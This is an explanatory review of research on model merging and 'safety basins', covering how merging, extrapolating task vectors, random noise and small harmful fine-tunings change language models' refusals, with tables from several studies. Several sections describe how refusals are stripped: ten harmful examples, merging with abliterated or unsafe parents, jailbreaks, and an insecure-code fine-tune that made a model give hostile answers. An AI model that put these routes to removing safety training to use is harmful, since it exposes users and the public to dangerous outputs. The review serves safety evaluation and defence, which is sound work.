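Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, tested 28 possible predictors on 190 pairs of image classifiers. The most useful was the distance between the two models' gradients, computed from ten examples per task. The distance between task vectors was also consistently linked to worse merges under all five methods they tried, although dropping all the weight measures barely changed the predictions. On tasks left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.45 to 0.70, which is high enough to rank candidates but too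 low to replace testing the merged model.

The two teams disagree about whether some models are inherently easy to merge. Rahamim and colleagues think ease of merging is mostly a property of the individual update, because their most robust adapters survived even when merged with fragile ones. But they had picked those adapters for surviving every earlier merge with random partners, so further survival is not very surprising. Zhou and colleagues found that the best predictors vary with the merging method, and they argue that the partner matters too. They studied a different kind of model, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

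### A mathematical bound, and what it leaves out

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem about how good a compromise between hidden states can be. Suppose that several parents receive the same inputs, and that the chosen layer's hidden state is a list of d numbers. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two parents' hidden states, as a root-mean-square average over inputs. Let D be the merged model's mean squared distance from whichever parent it matches worst. For the best possible merge, the theorem states that

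Δ²/4 ≤ D ≤ Δ²·d/(2(d + 1))

The right-hand side is an upper bound, meaning that some weighted average of the parents does at least this well. The paper's introduction describes it as a lower bound that no merge can beat, but the lower bound in the theorem and its proof is Δ²/4.

If two parents' hidden states are 2 apart, the best compromise is the midpoint, at a distance of 1 from each, so D is 1, which is the floor of Δ²/4. If three parents' hidden states form an equilateral triangle with sides of 2, the center is about 1.15 from each corner and D is about 1.33, which is the ceiling for d = 2. In a language model d is in the thousands, so the ceiling is very close to Δ²/2.

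The lower bound needs almost no assumptions, because no point can be closer than Δ/2 to both of two points that are Δ apart. The upper bound assumes linear mode connectivity, which here means that every weighted average of the parents has a low training loss. It also assumes that hidden states blend in the same proportions as weights. The proof treats the second assumption as a consequence of the first, but a low loss doesn't imply it. Networks aren't linear in their weights, and different hidden states can produce the same outputs, and therefore the same loss.

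The first assumption also conflicts with the collapse that the theory is meant to explain. If every weighted average of the eight specialists had a low loss on all eight tasks, linear averaging could not have cut the WNLI score from 78.9% to 19.7%. The ceiling therefore strictly applies only where merging already works.

Even where the bound holds, D measures distance, not accuracy, and the theorem gives no value of D above which a task fails. Δ also depends on the inputs. The team measured distances on GLUE questions and adapter tasks, so two parents that look compatible there might represent a long conversation or a harmful request quite differently from each other.

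### Merging whatever is available

People who download models to merge often choose fine-tunings that nobody designed to be combined. To imitate this, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected 12 public fine-tunings of each of four models, two Llama and two Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion weights. The set for the smaller Llama model included specialists in mathematics and coding, a home-automation model and a model for evaluating investment offers on the television show *Shark Tank*.

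The team merged random selections of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of the 12 checkpoints, with 15 selections of each size, and also merged all 12. They averaged each merged model's accuracy over 16 general benchmarks.

Besides task arithmetic and TIES, the team tried four newer methods. Model Stock moves the base model toward the average of the checkpoints, and moves it less when the checkpoints disagree. The other three work on the directions that singular value decomposition finds in each weight matrix. TSV-Merge keeps each checkpoint's strongest directions and makes them perpendicular to one another. Iso-C gives every direction of the combined change equal strength. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions, and they applied it on top of task arithmetic and TIES.

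The table gives the average change from the original model's accuracy, in percentage points, across the four models.

| Method | 2 checkpoints | 12 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
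| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Merging several fine-tuned checkpoints can improve on the original model, even though a single checkpoint was on average 1.11 points worse than it. With six or more checkpoints, task arithmetic beat the original model every time. For three of the four models, it also ended up ahead of the best individual checkpoint. The gains are small, though, and the losses can be much larger. Merging all 12 checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B with Iso-C lowered the score by 8.84 points.

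Averages were misleading here too. Iso-C lowered the smaller Llama model's average score by 2.48 points, but the same merge produced the largest gain on any single benchmark, 13.07% on a test of physical reasoning.

### Why the simplest method won

Hitit and colleagues trace the success of task arithmetic to a default setting in MergeKit, which divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. With that setting and λ = 1, task arithmetic is equivalent to plain averaging.

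Most of the task vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another. The average of 12 perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 0.29 times as long as each vector, so the merged model stays close to the original. Changing λ between 0.1 and 1.9 made little difference to accuracy, but λ = 10 caused a large drop. At λ = 10, each of the 12 task vectors has a coefficient of about 0.83, so the result is close to adding them all in full. When the team turned the setting off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose, even within the usual range.

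TIES discards small and conflicting changes, which would otherwise have canceled out. The team suspects that the large changes left over don't represent any shared skill in such a mixed collection. TIES got steadily worse as λ increased, so the main experiments used λ = 0.1. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the original model than the other methods, often several times as far.

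### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Merging eight models nearly always did substantial damage in Cao and colleagues' experiments, while Hitit and colleagues found that merging eight models by averaging gave a small but reliable improvement. Much of the difference arises because the two teams compared their merged models with different baselines.

Suppose the original model scores 55% on some task, its specialist scores 90% and the merged model scores 56%. By Cao and colleagues' measure, the merged model has lost 38% of the specialist's score. By Hitit and colleagues' main measure, it has gained one percentage point over the original. A merged model that kept nothing its parents had learned would therefore show a large loss in the first study and no change in the second.

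The two studies also used different tasks. Cao and colleagues tested models on each specialist's own subject, where fine-tuning had produced a high score that merging could lower. Hitit and colleagues used general benchmarks, on which fine-tuning had usually made the model slightly worse, so there were few gains for averaging to undo.

*Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (Tam, Kant and colleagues, 2024) found that as more models were merged, performance on the parents' own tasks tended to fall, while performance on tasks that no parent had been trained on tended to rise.

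Hitit and colleagues suggest that merging works less well when the parents lack clear, separate roles. In a side experiment with the Qwen3 models, they merged three mathematics models with three medical ones. With most methods, the result did about as well in each field as a merge of that field's models alone. But the GLUE specialists also had clear roles, and they collapsed when merged. Mathematics and medicine may have been easier to preserve because the tests used standard benchmark questions, many of which the original models could probably already answer.

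### What incoherence looks like in a merged model

Merging models, like excessive extrapolation, can produce a model that writes unusable text. This seems to have happened in some of the DARE results. On Qwen2.5-7B, DARE cut the CoLA score from 86.1% to 0% and the SST-2 score from 96.0% to 0%. Both tests have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed, or always gave the same answer, would get many questions right. A score of zero suggests that the model's replies contained no answer the scoring software could recognize, although Cao and colleagues report only the scores. The same merged model scored 63.2% on QQP, so a developer who tested it only on prompts like QQP's might not have noticed the breakdown.

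*MergeVLA* (2025) describes a similar failure in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot. The researchers merged four specialized versions, starting with the first of the language model's 32 blocks of layers and then merging more of them in order. With up to 8 blocks merged, the robot succeeded in roughly 80% of trials, but with more than 21 merged, it failed completely. They conclude that deeper layers conflict more. But the number of merged blocks increased along with their depth, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the failure.

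Fluent but wrong answers are harder to notice. On QQP, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2% under all five merging methods. Each merged model probably gave the same answer to nearly every pair of questions, and that answer was right 63.2% of the time, since five different sets of weights are unlikely to reach the same score through separate mistakes. A user who saw only one reply would have no reason to suspect this.

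Other merges lose one skill while the rest stay intact, as Qwen2.5-7B did with WNLI under linear averaging. Its performance on film reviews would not reveal the loss, so a developer has to test the missing skill directly. A merged model could stop refusing harmful requests in the same way. Hitit and colleagues' collection for the smaller Llama model included both a safety fine-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, edited to stop it refusing, but none of the 16 benchmarks measured refusals.

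A merged model can also pass a separate test of each skill and still fail when a task needs two of them together. To test for this, Tam and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a multilingual T5 model, each on a different task in a different language, then tested the merged models on new pairings of task and language. The merging methods that best preserved performance on the original models' tasks tended to do worse on the new pairings. The opposite was true for image classifiers, so scores on the original tasks don't reliably predict how well a merged model will combine skills. Song and Zheng warn that standard evaluations may overstate how well merging works because they test each ability in isolation.

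*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) suggests how large the gap between having skills and combining them can be, though its experiments are only an analogy for merging. Language models had learned separate skills for manipulating digits and editing records. On tasks that needed two skills, their average accuracy was at least 88% when they could apply the skills in two separate calls, but below 8% when they had to apply both in a single call.

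## How far can weights move before a model stops refusing harmful requests?

Most of the merging studies described so far did not test refusals. Other researchers have measured them by moving a safety-trained model's weights in steps and sending the model harmful requests at each step. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this method to introduce the idea of a safety basin, a region around the original weights in which the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Later work has confirmed that these basins exist and found that their width depends heavily on the direction in which the weights move.

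### Random steps away from a trained model

Peng and colleagues picked a random direction d and measured

f(α) = ASR of the model with weights θ + αd

where θ stands for the trained weights and α for the distance moved. They scaled d separately in each layer to the length of that layer's own weights, so α = 0.1 moves every layer by a tenth of its length. Take a layer with only two weights, (3, 4), whose length is 5. If the random direction is (0.6, −0.8), then α = 0.1 moves the layer by 0.5, to (3.3, 3.6). Without this scaling, noise that hardly affects one layer could ruin another with smaller weights.

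The team tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They took 20 steps along each line, with α ranging up to 0.5 on either side. At each step they gave the model the first 80 requests in AdvBench, and a program counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase.

In all four models, the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed near the trained weights, then rose almost all at once. The flat region surprised the researchers because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily that even small changes in any direction could have made the model unsafe. They found a similar region when they moved the weights in two random directions at once, used a second set of harmful requests, or judged responses with an AI classifier instead of the phrase list.

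### Do other abilities disappear as suddenly?

Peng and colleagues thought this sudden change was specific to safety. They moved Llama-2-7B-chat's weights along one random direction and tested the model on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Scores changed gradually, with a differently shaped curve for each subject. On abstract algebra, the model scored highest at α = 0.2, away from its trained weights.

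Chen and colleagues found the same sudden collapse in other abilities in their noise experiments. They attribute the gradual decline that Peng and colleagues reported to the scoring method. They say Peng and colleagues scored knowledge by the probability the model gave to answers, not by whether its written answers were right. A model can grow much less confident in a right answer before it switches to a wrong one, so a pass-or-fail score stays flat for longer than a probability score and then drops faster.

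In Chen and colleagues' coding tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 88% of the problems with no noise, 86% with noise of 0.002 per weight and 74% at 0.004. Its score then fell quickly, to 11% at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006.

This explanation seems right, and it means a sudden jump in ASR may partly reflect how researchers count refusals. The probability of refusing could start falling well before the first refusal disappears, and a test that counts only refusals would miss that decline.

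Behavior also changes inside the basin. Chen and colleagues made nine copies of Qwen2.5-7B, adding noise to the weights of each, and asked every copy for help hacking a government database. They sampled without randomness, so any difference between replies had to come from the weights. All nine copies refused, but their wording varied, and one offered advice on protecting data instead.

### Fluent output without refusals

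Peng and colleagues printed Llama-2-7B-chat's replies to two prompts at five points along one random line. One prompt was a simple arithmetic problem about a company's spending, and the other asked for a tutorial on computer viruses.

| α | Arithmetic problem | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct, with clear working | Starts to comply |
| 0 | Correct | Refuses |
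| 0.25 | Claims that information is missing | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

At α = −0.25 the model writes well and does arithmetic correctly, so it would pass a casual check, but it has stopped refusing harmful requests. Perplexity on 80 ordinary prompts stayed low until α went beyond 0.4 in either direction, so there is a range of negative values where the model is fluent but unsafe. Someone who extrapolates a model until its output starts to break down, and then backs off a little, could end up in such a range.

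At +0.25, which is just as far from the trained weights, the model still refused the harmful request but failed the arithmetic. These results come from single replies to two prompts, so they show that either refusal or arithmetic can fail first, but not how common each order is.

The order in which models lose safety and other abilities also varies. Chen and colleagues found that random noise destroyed coding before safety in their Llama and Qwen models, but Mistral lost safety with much less noise than it took to destroy its general knowledge. They also found that, as noise increased, three models that handle both images and text stopped refusing harmful requests before they lost the ability to read text in pictures. A developer can't assume that the loss of an easily noticed skill will warn them before safety fails.

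### Ten examples do what random noise does not

In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10 harmful examples for five epochs. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from about zero to 90% on the 80 requests, and from 0.2% to 85.2% on all 520 requests in AdvBench. When they trained on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, ASR stayed close to zero.

They describe the harmful fine-tuning as dragging the model out of its safety basin, and they conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside. This is a fair description, but it predicts little, because the basin is defined as the region where the model refuses. To predict whether fine-tuning will end refusals, a developer would need to know how far the basin extends in the direction that training will move the weights.

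Chen and colleagues measured how far various changes move the weights of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each distance below is the straight-line distance from that model, across all its weights.

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise at their estimate of the basin's size | 251 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
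| Going back to the base model | 26 |
| Moving to an official fine-tuned version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Moving to the Math version | 1,821 |

The harmful fine-tuning moved the weights about 1/3,500 as far as random noise that the model could tolerate. Chen and colleagues give different figures for the tolerable noise in different parts of their paper, from 0.003 to 0.01 or more per weight, but a factor of three hardly matters next to a factor of 3,500.

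They point out that common fine-tunings fall inside the basin, and argue that benign fine-tuning should therefore preserve a model's abilities. But the harmful fine-tuning also falls inside it, far closer to the center than the others, so a developer cannot use the radius for random noise to determine which fine-tunings are benign.

The base model is perhaps the most relevant entry for weight arithmetic. Base models generally lack the refusals that later training adds, yet the distance to this one is only about a tenth of the radius for random noise. Moving the 26 units to the base model undoes everything Qwen's developers did after pretraining, including the safety training.

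A long move toward another working model can also do less harm than a much shorter move in a random direction. A half-and-half blend of the chat and Math versions would lie about 910 units from each, more than three times the tolerable length of random noise. Yet the merges of that pair described earlier mostly scored between their parents on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although nobody tested whether they still refused harmful requests.

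### Why random noise mostly misses

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of the difference. They measure damage as the drop in the log-probability that a model gives to safe replies. For a small change Δθ from the safety-trained weights, assuming that training had made those weights the best possible for safety,

damage ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ

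F is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly a small move in each direction changes the model's probabilities for safe replies. If the move is random and has length η, the average damage is

η² × (sum of the sensitivities) / 2n

where n is the number of weights and the sensitivities are those that F records for n perpendicular directions. A random move divides its length among all n directions. If only a few of them matter for safety, nearly all of the movement is harmless.

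Suppose that 1,000 directions (a made-up number) matter in a model with 7 billion weights. A random step of length 251 would move the model only 251 × √(1,000 / 7,000,000,000), or about 0.095, along those directions. That is close to the total length of the harmful fine-tuning in the table, which presumably moves much more directly toward the most damaging weights.

Springer and colleagues argue that this protection doesn't last during ordinary fine-tuning, even on a subject like mathematics, where training has no obvious reason to move the weights in the few sensitive directions. Even if training starts out perpendicular to those directions, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend its path toward them. The drift into them then grows at least as fast as the square of training time, t². Damage grows with the square of the drift, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. At that rate, doubling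 the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

The law applies only early in training, and only if the curvature pulls the path that way. The team's experiments, on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, tested other parts of the account. A small number of directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. The team also scored how much each fine-tuning overlapped with those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated harmful data and bad medical or financial advice from most of the harmless datasets. It missed one set of ordinary-looking examples that made the models more harmful, and it did not clearly work for LoRA, which trains adapters.

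If someone fine-tunes a safety-trained model on another task and then multiplies the task vector by λ, the damage grows with λ² under the damage formula. Extrapolating to λ = 1.5 causes 2.25 times the damage at λ = 1, while λ = 0.5 causes a quarter of it. The formula holds only for small changes, and it describes probabilities, not refusal rates.

### A coding update with a narrow safety basin

Merging and extrapolation both move a model along directions that came from training, so the basin's width in those directions matters more than its width in random directions. Chen and colleagues measured the basin along two such directions, using data from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave hostile and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. A matching model fine-tuned on secure code did not.

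Chen and colleagues computed Qwen2.5-7B's gradient on each dataset and moved the weights along it. The model kept its general knowledge equally well in both directions, but it stopped refusing harmful requests after a much smaller move in the insecure-code direction. If someone added a task vector with a similar direction to improve a model's programming, a test of general knowledge would not reveal the loss of refusals.

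### Is the basin a narrow corridor?

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in each of three chat models. One was the alignment direction, which is the task vector from the base model to the safety-trained model. The other was the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights. The paper recorded the largest distance at which each model remained safe.

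| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The models tolerated between 13 and 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction, and the team calls the result a narrow safety basin. This is consistent with LoX, which moves the weights along much the same direction into a flatter region. But the team's measure takes the larger of the distances on the two sides, and moving the other way along the alignment direction eventually leads back to the base model. A large value therefore doesn't mean a developer can safely move both ways.

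Yang and colleagues use the finding to protect models during fine-tuning by penalizing any movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The share of unsafe replies was 17.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with the penalty, and accuracy on the news task was 84.3% both times. Averaged over four models, the penalty cut unsafe replies from 43.1% to 7.6%.

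The method works well in these tests, but the explanation for it is incomplete. The team treats directions perpendicular to the alignment direction as harmful because harmful fine-tuning was almost exactly perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. Random directions were also nearly perpendicular, at about 0.0085, yet Peng and colleagues had shown that models tolerate random movement fairly well. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so the penalty restricts nearly all movement. Some of its benefit may come simply from changing the model less.

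Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a set of directions that affects only safety but did not find one. For each of five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights, they identified the strongest directions in the alignment update and, separately, in an update from training only on safe replies. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay along those directions.

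Moving the weights along the strongest alignment directions had more effect than moving them the same amount along random ones, whatever the training data. It made the model trained on mathematics better at mathematics and the model trained on harmful data more harmful. The team then fine-tuned a model on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data and removed the part of the update along those directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as much, with a smaller loss of mathematical accuracy.

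These results could be consistent with those of Springer and colleagues, because a small set of directions could have equally large effects on refusals and on other abilities. But these results make it unlikely that a developer can subtract only the harmful part of a task vector before merging and keep the useful rest, at least with linear methods like these.

### VISAGE, a single score for the basin

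Peng and colleagues also proposed a way to compare basins. VISAGE is the average safety margin over randomly perturbed copies of a model:

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR), for α drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5

A higher score is better. The formula leaves out copies with an ASR of 100%. For example, if five copies have ASRs of 0, 0, 10, 70 and 100%, the last one is left out, the margins of the other four are 100, 100, 90 and 30, and the score is their average, 80. The team averages the score over three random directions, because three gave nearly the same result as eight in a trial.

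Because VISAGE leaves out the copies at 100%, it can give the same score to basins of very different widths. If one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond it, and another does the same up to α = 0.3, both score 100, although the second basin is three times as wide. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as a measure of average depth and leave measures of width to future work. Width would be more useful to someone planning to merge or extrapolate a model.

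VISAGE's main success was predicting which of two models would be safer after harmful fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-chat had a VISAGE score of 85.3, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 had a score of 73.3. The table shows their attack success rates (ASR) on all 520 requests.

| Harmful examples | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

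Llama-2 ranked ahead each time, but a random guess would put two models in the right order half the time. The starting ASRs also gave the right order, without any perturbed copies. The difference between the models mattered little in practice, since both complied with more than 80% of harmful requests after training on 10 examples. The team computed scores for other models but did not test whether those scores predicted anything.

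VISAGE also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The next table shows scores for the same weights with different prompts. (Vicuna-7B-v1.5 has a higher default score here than in the fine-tuning comparison, a discrepancy that Peng and colleagues don't explain.)

| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | Llama-2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
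| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None exists | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

The older Mistral model scored 53 points lower without its prompt, a far larger gap than between any two models with their usual prompts. Llama-2's prompt, which tells a model at length to avoid harmful content, gave higher scores than no prompt in every case. Peng and colleagues go further and say that it improves safety across models, but the newer Mistral and the older Vicuna scored higher with their own default prompts. A basin therefore depends on both the weights and the prompt. A merged model run without the prompt used in testing may stop refusing harmful requests after a much smaller change in weights than the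 tests suggest.

Later papers use VISAGE for other purposes. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare ways of protecting or restoring refusals, and reports a score of 56.1 for its own method, the best of those it compares. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines a model's drift during fine-tuning as the fall in its VISAGE score. It averages over 100 random directions and sets the range of α separately for each model. Scores from different papers can be compared only if the range, the requests and the prompt match. Using more random directions makes the average more precise, but still doesn't sample the directions that fine-tuning takes.

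### Larger models and other kinds of request

Larger models seem to tolerate more random noise in their weights. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2-chat than in the 7-billion-weight one. Chen and colleagues found that the basin in Qwen2.5 models kept widening up to 32 billion weights, where it was nearly twice as wide as at 7 billion. Neither result shows that larger models tolerate harmful fine-tuning better, because fine-tuning does not move the weights randomly.

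Training methods may also affect how far weights can move before a model stops refusing. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 127 million weights, adding random noise to the weights at each step of pretraining. This widened the basin for predicting ordinary text, and the models forgot less of their original training during later fine-tuning. The models were far too small to test for refusals.

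Almost all the safety measurements use plain harmful requests. Peng and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The public collection they used contained only six that had worked on Llama-2-7B-chat, and four of those worked again. Several failed after the weights were moved slightly in a random direction, probably because attackers had fitted the prompts closely to the original weights. A synthetic model may therefore resist its parents' known jailbreaks but still be vulnerable to new ones. The team notes that attackers could also design prompts to work on many nearby sets of weights at once.

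### Have newer or reasoning models been measured?

The language models in these basin maps date from 2023 and 2024 and come mainly from the Llama, Mistral, Vicuna, Qwen and Gemma families. Most have 7 to 9 billion weights. The results are similar enough across families that other models of that size probably have some kind of basin too. The basin's width in current frontier models is unknown, and outside researchers can't measure it in models whose weights are private.

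None of these studies mapped the basin of a reasoning model, and there is evidence that reasoning affects refusals even when the weights stay fixed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models that can answer with or without thinking. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
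|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference was statistically significant for the three smaller models. Latif and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 3, one that answers directly and one that reasons. On one set of harmful requests, the direct version gave unsafe answers 9.8% of the time and the reasoning version 15.3%, though the two also differed in their training data and goals.

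The audit covered released models and did not map the weights around them, so it can't show whether reasoning makes a basin narrower. But its results mean that a developer who moves the weights of a model like Qwen3 has to measure refusals with thinking on and with thinking off, because the basin's edge may differ between the two modes.

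## Does merging pass on, dilute or restore safety training?

In the basin studies, researchers moved the weights of one safety-trained model in directions they picked for measurement. In a merge, the direction comes from the other parent, which may refuse harmful requests more or less often than the first. Some merged models have taken on an unsafe parent's behavior, some have lost part of a safe parent's safety training, and others have regained refusals that a fine-tuned parent had lost.

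### How much of the safety update is left

Let θ0 be the weights of a base model, τs the change in weights from safety training, and τa and τb the changes from training on two skills. Four common merges treat τs differently.

| Merge | Resulting weights |
|---|---|
| Average of a safety-trained model and a specialist without safety training | θ0 + ½τs + ½τa |
| Average of two specialists that both started from the safety-trained model | θ0 + τs + ½τa + ½τb |
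| Average of a safety-trained model and its own later fine-tune | θ0 + τs + ½τa |
| Base model plus both task vectors at full strength | θ0 + τs + τa |

Of the three averages, only the one with a specialist that never had safety training shrinks τs. The other two keep τs at full strength and shrink the skill updates, along with any damage those updates did to refusals.

This bookkeeping can't predict how often a merged model will refuse, because a skill update may reverse part of τs and networks aren't linear in their weights. But it does explain why studies that seem to test the same operation reach opposite conclusions about safety.

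### What an unsafe parent does to a merge

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, ran the first systematic test of safety in merged language models. They merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH2-7B, a science and mathematics model, and separately merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model. They then tested each model on 1,733 harmful prompts from the public BeaverTails collection and used the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the replies. The paper reports the share of safe replies, and ASR in the table is 100% minus that share. All the merges in the table use TIES.

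| Model | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained parent | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| Specialist parent | 35.2% | 51.7% |
| Merge from a grid search | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| Merge from an evolutionary search, scored on specialist questions | 38.4% | 20.2% |
| Merge from an evolutionary search, scored on specialist questions and refusals | 21.9% | 4.0% |

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", describes the Mistral merges fairly well but is too strong for the Llama merge from the grid search, whose ASR was much closer to the safe parent's than to the specialist's.

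Akiba and colleagues found their Japanese mathematics model by evolutionary search on specialist questions. For the Mistral pair, the same method produced a merge less safe than either parent. This also happened on a larger scale with a merge of Mistral, MAmmoTH and WizardMath, another mathematics model. The least safe of those three had an ASR of 35.0%, and the merge had 50.9%. Refusals didn't count toward the search's score, so the search could select mixing weights that made the merge refuse less often.

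### Adding refusals to the search

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to treat safety as one more skill that the merge has to keep. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, put the questions to all the parents, and kept one refusal for each question. They also had the specialists write and answer questions in their own fields. The search then chose mixing weights that minimized

L = L_safety + 0.3 × L_specialist

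where each term is the merged model's loss on one of the two sets of answers. Safety improved in every comparison with the search on specialist questions, at almost no cost in skill. The Llama merge scored 73.6% on biomedical tests, compared with 74.1% for the grid search and 71.8% for OpenBioLLM itself. Raising the factor from 0.3 to 1 pushed ASR from 4.0% to 11.1% and did not improve accuracy.

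Part of this gain came from a weak baseline. When the team replaced the generated questions with real ones, the search on specialist questions alone reached an ASR of 10.3%, down from 20.2%. Adding refusals lowered this to 3.8%, an improvement of 6.5 points instead of 16. Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals for the search and graded the finished models, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

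The method only sets mixing weights, so it needs at least one parent that already refuses well. Even with such a parent, the best merge of the three Mistral-based models had an attack success rate of 18.9%, more than twice that of Mistral alone.

### Blending back toward the base model

Developers sometimes blend an instruct model with its own base model to reduce the overconfidence that instruction training causes. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that instruction training raised the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B from 0.02 to 0.53 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Blending back toward the base model partly reversed this increase, and blends near the midpoint between the two models also answered more questions correctly than either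 model alone.

They tested the safety of blends of Gemma-3-12B and of Qwen2.5-7B on ToxiGen and WMDP. ToxiGen tests toxicity, and a higher score is safer. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and a higher score means more of that knowledge. The Gemma results are below, where λ = 0 is the base model.

| λ | ToxiGen | WMDP | Follows instructions (IFEval) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
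| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4% | 42.4% |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5% | 44.1% |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2% | 41.4% |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1% | 39.8% |

Gemma lost one point of instruction following and about two thirds of its ToxiGen gain when moved a tenth of the way back to its base model. Over the same distance, Qwen lost its entire ToxiGen gain, falling from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3. Hu and colleagues suggest λ = 0.5 as a simple default for accuracy and calibration, but neither model kept any ToxiGen gain at that setting. They do tell developers to run thorough safety tests before using such a blend.

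SmolLM3 is also a blend at λ = 0.9, though not with a base model. These results show that keeping 90% of an update can be too little to preserve refusals, but not that SmolLM3 lost them.

It is less clear what the ToxiGen scores measure. Gemma's base model and its first three blends all scored exactly 43.2, which would be unlikely if the test counted toxic replies. Hu and colleagues ran their evaluations with a standard software package whose version of ToxiGen has a model judge whether statements are hateful. If they used that version, the four models probably gave the same answer to every statement, and the blends lost an ability to recognize hate speech. That would still be a loss from safety training, but it differs from a loss of refusals, which neither test measured.

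### Is the public base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that blends like these add no new risk, because the base model is already public and any blend of it with its instruct version is at least as safe as the base model. They call the base model the "Safety Floor".

The WMDP scores, which measure hazardous knowledge, mostly support this for the two model pairs tested, since no blend scored more than 2.6 points above its base model. But the paper's statement that no blend is less safe than its base model doesn't quite match its results. All nine Gemma blends scored above their base model on hazardous knowledge, and all nine Qwen blends scored below theirs on ToxiGen. These differences are small and may be partly noise.

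WMDP was also unlikely to reveal a problem. Gemma's base and instruct models scored within 0.2 points of each other on it, so instruction training had barely changed the model's knowledge. Safety training mostly changes what a model will do with its knowledge, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test that.

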